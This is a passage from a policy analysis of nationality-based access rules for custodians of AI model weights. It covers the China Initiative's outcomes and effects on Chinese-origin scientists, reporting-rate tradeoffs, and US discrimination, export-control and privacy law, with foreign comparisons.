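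The prosecutors had successes, including the conviction of the Harvard chemist Charles Lieber. But several of their best-known cases fell apart:

- **Gang Chen**, a mechanical engineer at MIT, was under arrest on January 14, 2021, and his lab closed and his research group dispersed. A year later the government dropped the charges, admitting that it could no longer meet its burden of proof, according to Dechert's *Department of Justice “China Initiative” Dead in Name, Alive in Substance*. Chen argued that prosecutors had failed to obtain and hand over evidence that the Energy Department never expected him to disclose the activities in question, AIP, the American Institute of Physics, reported.
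- **Anming Hu** won an acquittal on all charges in September 2021. The judge found that prosecutors had not proved he intended to deceive NASA, according to NextShark's *Trump’s China Initiative could soon make a comeback*.
- **Franklin Tao**, a chemical engineer at the University of Kansas, had four convictions. A federal judge reversed three of them in September 2022, as Robitzski, in *Department of Justice Ends Controversial China Initiative*, notes, and an appeals court overturned the last in 2024.

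Matthew Olsen, the head of the department's National Security Division, ended the Initiative on February 23, 2022, after a months-long review, and a broader strategy against several hostile states replaced it. He still regarded the Chinese government as a significant threat, but he thought the Initiative had "helped give rise to a harmful perception" that the department used lower standards in China cases and viewed ethnic Chinese people differently, The Washington Times (2022) reported. His criticism concerned how people saw the programme and was not a finding that prosecutors were biased.

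Thorp (2022), the editor-in-chief of the *Science* journals, wrote in *The China Initiative must end* that investigators had found very little evidence of anyone transferring trade secrets to China.

### What happened to the scientists

Between December 2021 and March 2022, Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 academics of Chinese origin at US universities. They found that 72 percent did not feel safe as researchers, 35 percent felt unwelcome in the United States and 61 percent had thought about leaving. Of those who had held federal grants, 45 percent wanted to avoid applying for more. Yet 89 percent wanted to contribute to American leadership in science.

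These percentages are probably too high. The survey reached people through the Asian American Scholar Forum, a group founded in response to Chen's case, and through Chinese American professional associations. Xie and colleagues warn that people who felt harmed were more likely to answer, and that respondents knew what the survey was for. Two similar surveys gave largely consistent results, though they could share the same biases.

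Publication and grant records don't depend on who answers a survey. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) uses them to study a parallel campaign by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which began asking universities in 2018 about researchers' undisclosed foreign funding. By July 2021, the cases NIH had disclosed involved 214 scientists, 90 percent of them because of links with China. *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) covers scientists in many fields. Flynn and colleagues studied researchers by ethnicity, which they inferred from names.

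| | Who may have been affected | Comparison group | Change relative to that group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | 35,140 US life scientists who had published with colleagues in China | 78,086 who had published with colleagues in other foreign countries | 2.1% fewer papers and 10.1% fewer citations |
| Li and colleagues | 6,926 US scientists with at least three papers co-written with Chinese scientists | 13,685 similar scientists with other foreign co-authors | 17.5% less federal funding a year; 8% had stopped publishing by the end of 2021, compared with 5% |
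| Flynn and colleagues | Ethnically Chinese researchers in the United States | Other researchers | 8–11% lower productivity and a 10% higher rate of exit |

The losses were uneven. Many scientists in the study by Li and colleagues switched topics, which seems to have protected some of their funding but gave Asian scientists no clear protection. Jia and colleagues found larger declines among Asian scientists in work funded by the NIH or by China. The NIH's director, Monica Bertagnolli, later acknowledged that Asian and Asian American colleagues "may feel targeted and alienated", in remarks quoted in *Pandora's Box*, an article about the politicisation of health research.

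It is much harder to say how much of this the Initiative caused. Flynn and colleagues found that many of the effects began around 2016, two years before it started. In the survey, people who felt unsafe blamed anti-Asian hatred almost as often as government investigations (65 and 67 percent). The number of Chinese engineers and computer scientists who moved from American to Chinese institutions rose by about 15 percent a year after the Initiative began, from 196 in 2018 to 298 in 2021, but it had already been growing by about 12 percent a year since 2010.

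The most useful finding for an AI company may be that the effects extended to people whom nobody was investigating. Flynn and colleagues saw effects among ethnically Chinese scientists from third countries, those with no professional ties to China, and people who were probably Chinese Americans. They attribute this to perceived hostility more than to any formal policy. A company that restricts only X's nationals could therefore frighten Mira and Dale too.

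### The defenders' reply

Defenders of the China Initiative say the threat was real and the decision to end the program was political. Ziemnick's *Department of Justice Announces the End of the China Initiative* (National Association of Scholars, 2022) points to pressure on Joe Biden that began before he took office. In September 2025, the House Appropriations Committee voted 34 to 28 for a spending package that would have required the Justice Department to restore the Initiative's policies. Representative Tom Cole called this necessary to counter Chinese technology theft, according to Advancing Justice–AAJC's *House drops effort to revive China Initiative*. Lawmakers dropped the requirement in early 2026 after opposition from universities and Asian American groups (Chemistry World, *Bid to resurrect US government's controversial 'China Initiative' fails*).

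The Initiative may also have slowed Chinese science. Aghion, Antonin and colleagues (2025) compared researchers in China who had worked with Americans to those who had worked with Europeans, and estimated that the Initiative cut the first group's yearly citations by 6 percent. Its defenders could count that as a benefit, but American scientists with Chinese collaborators also lost citations.

Supporters of nationality limits also reply that an access rule harms each person much less than a prosecution does. Nobody would arrest Tomas, close his lab or put his name in the news. He would know the rule before he applied, and he could do other work at the same company.

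An access rule also needs much less evidence than a prosecution. Prosecutors had to prove their case against Hu, and he went free when they couldn't. Tomas faces no charge that he could disprove. The Initiative charged about two dozen academics, but a broad access rule could exclude hundreds of people at a single company.

The laws behind most of the academic cases were neutral as written. Lying on a federal grant application is a crime for anyone, and Lieber was an American-born scientist with no Chinese ancestry. Critics objected mainly to how investigators chose whom to examine. In testimony to the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, Yang (2026) called the Initiative a cautionary tale about "conflating ethnicity with threat". Companies that prefer neutral rules or tie-based vetting could repeat much of what went wrong if, for example, they made everyone disclose their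 foreign contacts but audited only people with Chinese names and fired them for omissions.

### Does unequal treatment reduce reporting?

The security objection to nationality rules is that unequal treatment makes people trust their employer less, and that people with less trust are less likely to report a threat. The studies of Chinese-origin scientists give the first claim reasonable support, at least for universities and the federal government. The second claim is mostly inference. No one seems to have published a direct test, which would compare how often threatened employees came forward at companies with and without a nationality rule.

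The nearest evidence comes from the survey, in which 84 percent of the 445 academics who wanted to avoid federal grants feared legal liability for mistakes in forms and disclosures. A similar fear might keep an engineer away from the security team if she isn't sure whether she should have reported a dinner with an official last year. But she would have much more at stake if someone had threatened her father, and her employer can promise leniency, which a grant form doesn't offer.

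Some evidence points the other way. A 2025 study by Sim and Hong, which Flynn and colleagues cite, found that US–China tensions increased the work effort of highly skilled Chinese immigrants in American private companies. People under suspicion may try harder to look loyal, and some might report more contacts. But working longer hours doesn't show that they would admit to being vulnerable.

The effect could also differ between the people a rule excludes and the people it leaves in place. Tomas might find it easier to report a threat once he has no special access to lose. Mira still has her access, so she is the one X would now call, and she may see the rule as a sign that the company would remove her access too if it thought hard about her parents.

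The more approaches a restriction prevents, the further reporting can fall before the restriction does more harm than good. Suppose X would approach 100 employees over several years, a report always stops the approach, and every unreported approach is equally likely to succeed. If 40 percent of employees report, 60 approaches go unreported. If a nationality rule prevents ten approaches but the reporting rate falls below a third, more than 60 of the remaining 90 go unreported, and the company is worse off.

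| Approaches the rule prevents | The rule does net harm if reporting falls from 40% to below | The rule does net harm if reporting falls from 10% to below |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 100 | 37% | 5% |
| 10 of 100 | 33% | It can't |
| 30 of 100 | 14% | It can't |

The objection is therefore strongest at a company where many people already report and the rule prevents little. If hardly anyone reports, there is little trust to lose, and even a rule everybody resents could reduce theft. The table probably understates the value of trust, because the company can also learn about X's other targets from a single report.

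Lost trust may be slow to return. Junming Huang, a co-author of the survey, said that Chinese scientists' attitudes took about a year to change after the Initiative began and would take longer to recover, according to Physics World's *Survey finds a third of Chinese scientists in the US feel unwelcome*. A company that lifted a nationality rule after 12 months might still receive fewer reports for some time.

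### After the arrest at OpenAI

So far there is little public evidence of how OpenAI's employees reacted when Alfozan, a foreign colleague, was arrested in October 2026. The public accounts mostly give the two sides of the criminal case. *Lawyer of arrested OpenAI engineer says allegations are 'wholly out of character'* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Alfozan's lawyer called the arrest a surprise and the allegations "wholly out of character", and said he was "proud" to work at OpenAI. These accounts don't show whether other Saudi employees are now less willing to talk to the security team.

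OpenAI could find out by comparing the reports it received before and after the arrest. It would need to count reports about colleagues separately from reports by people who had themselves received a threat or an offer. An arrest could easily lead to more reports about colleagues and fewer from the people X had approached, and the total would then hide the drop.

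## What the law allows employers and governments to do

American law treats the same nationality restriction differently depending on whether a company chose it, an export rule required it or a government contract did. Suppose an AI company refuses to let citizens of a hostile state become custodians of its model weights. The refusal could be illegal discrimination if the company adopted the rule on its own, but if the government imposed the rule, the company could be breaking the law by ignoring it.

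### A rule the company chooses

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main U.S. federal law against job discrimination, forbids employers to treat people worse in hiring, firing, pay or other conditions of work because of their national origin (*42 U.S.C. § 2000e–2*). Citizenship isn't on its list of protected traits. In *Espinoza v. Farah Manufacturing* (1973), the Supreme Court held that an employer could turn away non-citizens without breaking Title VII, unless the citizenship rule had the purpose or effect of discriminating by national origin.

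A narrow rule excludes fewer talented people than a broad one, but it is more exposed to a claim under Title VII. A company that turns away every foreign person can argue that it cares only about citizenship rather than national origin. A company that turns away citizens of X but accepts Canadians and Indians will struggle to make that argument, because nearly everyone it excludes comes from X.

The company might reply that Tomas, the citizen of X on a work visa, keeps his salary and misses only one assignment. That defence became weaker in 2024, when the Supreme Court decided *Muldrow v. City of St. Louis*. A police sergeant had sued after her department moved her out of its intelligence division at the same pay. The Court held that she had to show some harm to the terms of her job, but that the harm didn't have to be significant.

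A company can't invoke Title VII's national security exception on its own authority. The job, or access to the place where it is done, must be subject to a requirement under a security programme based on a federal statute or executive order, and the person must have failed to meet that requirement. The matching regulation, *The national security exception* in the Code of Federal Regulations, refers back to the same conditions. The SL5 Standard is a private design, so adopting it voluntarily wouldn't qualify a company for the exception.

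Another exception lets an employer consider national origin when it is a genuine occupational qualification, "reasonably necessary" to running the business. Courts read this narrowly. In *Western Air Lines v. Criswell* (1985), a case about an airline's age limit for flight engineers, the Supreme Court said the airline needed reason to believe either that nearly everyone it excluded would be unsafe or that judging them individually was highly impractical. The second possibility resembles the best argument for the narrow rule, that nobody can check Tomas's past in X, but it wouldn't justify excluding a citizen of X who grew up in Toronto.

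An employee can win a discrimination claim by showing that national origin was a motivating factor in a decision, even if other factors also motivated it. A company that vets candidates for foreign ties therefore faces less legal risk if it asks only about relatives, property and conduct than if it also gives a little weight to where a candidate comes from.

### Citizenship and ancestry

A separate statute in the Immigration and Nationality Act (INA), *8 U.S.C. § 1324b* (2020), prohibits employers with more than three employees from discriminating by citizenship status when they hire, fire or recruit for a fee. It protects US citizens, refugees, people with asylum and most permanent residents. Tomas is on a work visa, so he can't bring this kind of claim.

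Lena, the permanent resident who owns an apartment in X, can usually claim the statute's protection. But she loses it if she doesn't apply for US citizenship within six months of becoming eligible, which for most permanent residents happens after five years. Someone with property in a country that forbids dual citizenship may have good reason to delay applying, so the statute could leave out some of the permanent residents who worry employers most.

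The law also applies only to hiring, recruitment and firing. It covers a refusal if Lena applies to be a custodian from another company, but may not if she already works at the company and asks to move into the job. An employer may prefer a US citizen to an equally qualified non-citizen when choosing between two finalists, but this doesn't allow a manager to rule Lena out in advance.

A much older law, section 1981 of Title 42, gives everyone in the United States the same right to make and enforce contracts, including employment contracts, "as is enjoyed by white citizens". In *Saint Francis College v. Al-Khazraji* (1987), the Supreme Court held that the section covers discrimination based on ancestry or ethnic characteristics. It would therefore protect Dale if a manager kept him off a project because of his surname, and Mira if the manager's real reason was her ethnicity rather than her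 parents' address.

Courts disagree about whether section 1981 also stops private employers from discriminating against non-citizens. The federal appeals court in New Orleans said in 1987 that it doesn't, and the one in New York said in 1998 that it does. In 2024 the appeals court that covers California allowed an American to sue Meta under the section for allegedly preferring visa holders, which suggests that this court also reads the section as covering citizenship. Tomas might have a claim there that he lacks under the INA.

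How much an employer owes could depend on which statute applies. Title VII caps most damages beyond lost pay at $300,000 per person, even for the largest employers, while section 1981 has no cap. The INA's penalties are far smaller. The statute sets them at $250 to $2,000 for each person discriminated against in a first violation, though regulations have since raised the amounts for inflation. A judge can also order the employer to hire the person and pay up to two years of back pay.

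### When export law requires it

The deemed-export rule, which treats sharing controlled technology with a foreign person as an export, gives a company firmer legal ground than its own policy does, but for a narrower restriction. The process has five steps, which closely match the advice that Buchalter (2026), a law firm, gives to technology employers:

1. The company works out whether the technology is controlled and under which rules. The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover commercial technology that also has military uses, and the State Department's ITAR covers arms.
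2. It checks whether the employee is a foreign person. If not, no authorisation is necessary.
3. If so, it works out which country the release would count as an export to.
4. It checks whether a release to that country needs a licence, and whether an exception applies.
5. If it needs a licence, the company applies and keeps the employee away from the technology until officials decide. They may approve the licence on condition that the company follows its technology control plan.

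Permanent residents drop out at the second step along with citizens, because the rules treat people as American once the United States has accepted them for permanent residence or protection. What they left behind doesn't affect this, so Lena's apartment in X is irrelevant.

The two sets of rules differ at the third step. The EAR consider only a person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. The ITAR count every country where the person has ever held citizenship or is now a permanent resident. If Tomas had become a Canadian citizen before moving to California, the Commerce Department would treat a release to him as an export to Canada, while the State Department would treat it as an export to both Canada and X. The Commerce Department would ignore X, even though it is the state most able to coerce him. The State Department would count X even if he had given up his citizenship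 there and no longer knew anyone in the country.

Whether a technology falls under the ITAR or the EAR matters most for Chinese nationals, who face a policy of denial under the ITAR but at least have a chance of approval under the EAR. But as Just Security points out, an AI company can't always tell in advance which rules will apply to what its model is about to write.

Model weights have mostly fallen outside this system. In January 2025 the Commerce Department published the AI diffusion rule, which would have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models to much of the world. In May 2025, just before companies had to comply, it announced that it would rescind the rule. While the June 2026 order was in force, it gave Anthropic a legal reason to keep employees like Tomas away from two of its models.

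### What export law doesn't justify

Anthropic had no similar reason to fire anyone or stop hiring foreigners, because export rules restrict what a company may share. The U.S. Department of Justice's *How to Avoid Immigration-Related Discrimination when Complying with U.S. Export Control Laws* (2024) tells employers that neither the ITAR nor the EAR contains hiring requirements. A company therefore shouldn't advertise a job as open only to US citizens because it involves controlled technology. It should ask about citizenship for export purposes only if the job requires access to that technology, and should explain why.

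Covington's *Achieving Compliance in Hiring Under US Export Control and Anti-Discrimination Laws* (2024) explains that the exceptions in discrimination law are awkward to apply here because neither set of export rules flatly bans transfers to foreign persons. An employer may be able to get a licence, so the exceptions do not clearly let it disqualify someone just because the export rules affect them. According to Bloomberg Law's *Tips to Avoid Discrimination When Hiring for Export Controls Jobs*, the Justice Department expects an employer to accommodate the new hire where practical, by keeping them away from the technology for a reasonable time until it can get a licence.

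Until at least September 2021, General Motors wrongly required permanent residents to show an unexpired foreign passport before they could start work. Permanent residents didn't need export authorisation, so the company had no reason to ask for the passport. GM had also merged its export checks with its checks on permission to work, which led it to demand unnecessary documents from other new employees who weren't citizens. GM agreed to pay $365,000, retrain staff and accept monitoring, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Secures Agreement with General Motors and Announces a New Resource*. Hogan Lovells' *US export controls compliance while avoiding immigration-related discrimination* (2023) dates the department's action to April 18, 2023.

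GM's rule would also have been bad security at an AI company worried about coercion. To keep an unexpired passport, Lena would have to renew it with X's government, which could use the renewal to pressure her. Her employer would be forcing her to keep a tie it might otherwise want her to give up.

The penalties help explain why employers restrict more than the law requires. A wilful export violation can bring up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine, while a first offence under the INA costs a large company very little. A cautious lawyer weighing these risks will advise excluding a doubtful candidate.

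### When a government contract requires it

A government contract can allow a company to exclude people whom export law treats as American. The INA's ban on citizenship discrimination doesn't apply when a federal, state or local government contract requires the discrimination. Since only US citizens can get security clearances, a company hiring for classified work under such a contract can turn down Lena as well as Tomas.

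Mira, the US citizen with parents in X, can apply. If officials refuse her a clearance because of her parents, Title VII's national-security exception lets the company reject her for that position, since she hasn't met a requirement of a federal security programme. For the same reason, the company could reject the engineer who lost his clearance case over his parents in China.

The contract has to require the restriction, though, so a company with one classified project can't use that project to justify a citizens-only rule for its commercial research team. The INA's exception also covers only citizenship status. If an agency wrote a contract that barred people born in a particular country, including naturalised Americans, the company would need to show that the bar falls under Title VII's separate exception, and the government might have to defend it under the Constitution.

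| Applying to be a weight custodian | The company chose to exclude citizens of X | Export rules control the weights | A contract requires a clearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomas, work visa | Could bring a Title VII claim, and perhaps one under section 1981 | Can take the job, but can't use the weights until the company has a licence | The company can refuse him |
| Lena, permanent resident | Could also bring an INA claim if she applies from outside and still has its protection | The company must treat her like a citizen | The company can refuse her |
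| Mira, naturalised citizen | The rule doesn't cover her | The company must treat her like any other citizen | The company can refuse her if officials deny her a clearance |

Governments can fund research without imposing a citizenship rule. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research Security Policies* (2025) describes the conditions that agencies attach to grants for basic and applied research, including disclosure requirements, security training and a ban on joining certain foreign talent programmes. These policies mostly address risky relationships and behaviour rather than control who may see the information. They still rest on a directive that President Reagan issued in 1985, which made classification the proper way to restrict such research when national security requires it.

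An agency could set similar terms for an AI company by requiring every custodian, whatever their citizenship, to disclose relatives and property abroad. This would provide much of the benefit of tie-based vetting without automatically excluding Tomas. But conditions that suit research meant for publication may not be strict enough for model weights that a company never intends to release.

### Enforcement since 2025

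The Justice Department's priorities have changed more than the law has. The opening of the INA provision was unchanged in a copy of the U.S. Code's *Unfair immigration-related employment practices* checked in April 2026. But in February 2025 the department dropped its most prominent case about export rules and hiring, an August 2023 suit against SpaceX. The suit alleged that SpaceX turned away refugees and people with asylum on the mistaken ground that export law allowed it to hire only citizens and permanent residents.

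In 2025 the department also revived a programme aimed at employers that prefer visa holders to American workers. The same statute supports both kinds of case. Bloomberg Government's *Little-Known Part of Immigration and Nationality Act Packs a Punch* notes that the statute reflects concern for both American workers and immigrants with permission to work. The article also describes an earlier $14 million settlement in which Facebook resolved allegations about its visa and green-card practices.

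An AI company that restricts foreign staff is therefore less likely to face a federal lawsuit than it was in 2023, but its employees can still bring claims themselves. Lena has 180 days to file a charge under the INA. If she alleges deliberate discrimination and the government hasn't brought a case within 120 days, she gets another 90 days to take her own complaint to an administrative law judge. Tomas can sue under Title VII after going through a federal agency, although a worker whose visa depends on his employer may be reluctant to do so. Enforcement priorities can also change again while a policy adopted in 2026 is still in force.

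### Neutral measures carry legal risks too

A rule that applies to everyone can still violate Title VII if it disproportionately harms people of one national origin. An employee must first show this disproportionate harm. The company must then show that the rule is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. Even if the company does so, the employee can win by showing that it refused to adopt a less harmful alternative.

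Suppose Mira challenges a rule that makes her report every weekly call to her parents. The company could probably justify asking a custodian about close relatives in X. It would have more trouble defending the weekly reports if she had offered to report only changes. An executive order in April 2025 made this kind of case a low priority for federal agencies, but it couldn't repeal the statute, and employees can still sue.

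Background checks raise a different problem in California, where most leading AI companies have their headquarters. The state's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act (ICRAA) regulates reports by outside investigators on a person's character, reputation and way of life. According to the text published by FindLaw, an employer must tell the candidate about the report in a separate document, name the agency, describe the nature and scope of the investigation and get written permission. If the candidate ticks a box asking for a copy, the employer must send one within three business days of receiving the report.

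That could tell a spy what investigators had found and missed. It could also expose a source, such as a former classmate who described a candidate's links to an intelligence service.

The law waives these duties if the employer orders the report because it suspects the person of wrongdoing. This helps when a company has caught someone copying files, but not in the usual coercion case, because a company that investigates Mira over her parents doesn't suspect her of anything. It could avoid most of the rules on outside investigators by doing the checks itself, although California entitles people to copies of public records that an employer gathers about them.

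Some of the monitoring in the SL5 and RAND designs also needs care:

- California's main privacy law has covered employees' data since 2023. Companies must tell staff what they collect, and citizenship and immigration status count as sensitive information.
- California generally requires everyone's consent before someone records a confidential conversation, so a company can't secretly record a meeting room to find out who is leaking.
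- California employers generally can't demand access to employees' personal social media accounts, except in some investigations. The RAND framework's review of social media posts would have to rely mainly on posts that are public or that staff agree to submit.
- Illinois requires written consent before a private company collects fingerprints or face scans, which many secure rooms use to control entry.

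None of these laws rules out strong neutral controls. A company can log every action on its own systems if it tells staff. The laws mostly make secret or intrusive monitoring harder, and they protect people like Tomas and Mira, whom a nervous security team would otherwise watch most closely.

### Proposals to change the law

Tom Lyons, a former CIA officer who co-founded a group that counters economic espionage, wants Congress to override ICRAA. In *Written Testimony Before the Senate Judiciary Committee*, Lyons (2026) argues that the law in effect prevents counterintelligence checks because it requires employers to share the assessment with the candidate, which he says nobody should do. He also wants companies, particularly in technology, to have federal authority to check employees for foreign influence, and wants such checks to be compulsory for every federal contractor and grant recipient.

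As written, ICRAA allows the checks but requires companies to disclose them, which gives candidates a chance to correct mistakes. Under Just Security's proposal, which is narrower than Lyons's, Congress would override only particular procedures, only for defined sensitive jobs at AI companies, and would leave the rest of the state's protections in place. Where it did override them, Congress could still let a candidate challenge the basic facts before an independent reviewer, without showing the candidate the sources.

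A separate proposal in Congress probably wouldn't help. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a bipartisan draft that would bar states for three years from enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". That wording doesn't seem to cover ICRAA, a general law about background checks that long predates today's AI companies.

Several of Lyons's other ideas would make neutral measures stronger. He wants researchers whom China pressures under its National Intelligence Law to be able to report the coercion, cooperate with investigators and receive "protection rather than prosecution". An employer can't promise that. If Mira had already given X one document, such a promise might persuade her to come forward before giving it a second.

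He would also offer money or immigration benefits to people who expose theft networks, and tax credits to companies that pay for insider-threat monitoring. Another proposal would make it a crime to knowingly accept money or other benefits from a foreign organisation that the government had designated for economic espionage. Companies could then dismiss an employee for taking the payments without having to prove theft. Such a law would have covered someone like Charles Lieber, the Harvard chemist, but not an employee whom a state threatened instead of paying.

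Lyons says Chinese nationals are often the first victims of their government's system, and he doesn't propose barring them from jobs. But his compulsory checks would cover an enormous number of people, including grant-funded researchers who intend to publish their work. The government already struggles to screen a much smaller group.

### Rules in Florida, the Netherlands and Australia

American states have less freedom than the federal government to restrict foreigners. Since *Graham v. Richardson* (1971), courts have generally demanded a very strong reason when a state treats permanent residents worse than citizens, but have deferred much more to Congress and the president. A 2023 Florida law restricts public universities from hiring or working with people from seven countries, including China. Two Chinese doctoral students and a professor sued in 2024, arguing that the law discriminated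 against Chinese people and interfered with federal control of immigration. A state that tried to bar Chinese nationals from its AI companies would face both arguments.

After the UN Security Council adopted sanctions against Iran's nuclear programme in 2006, the Dutch government barred Iranian nationals from certain nuclear sites and specialised courses unless they got an exemption. The Dutch Supreme Court ruled against the restrictions in December 2012. Nobody disputed that keeping nuclear knowledge from Iran's government was a legitimate aim, but the court found that the state hadn't adequately justified singling people out by nationality to achieve it.

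The case is the closest foreign parallel to a nationality rule for algorithmic insights, because it also concerned knowledge that people could carry in their heads. An American court might well defer more to the federal government. But if an AI company has a European office, a rule its lawyers approved in San Francisco could be unlawful in Europe.

Australia has dealt with the conflict between security rules and discrimination law case by case. American arms-export rules led Australian defence firms to ask about employees' nationalities and keep some of them away from American technology. State discrimination laws forbade this, so the firms applied to state tribunals and regulators for exemptions. They received many, usually for a few years at a time and with conditions, such as reporting on how they used the exemption.

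An interim nationality rule for custodians of model weights could work the same way, and an outside body, rather than an executive, would decide whether the company could renew it. But Australian firms could usually cite a specific foreign regulation. A company acting on its own fear of coercion would need evidence that excluding someone like Tomas reduces the risk.
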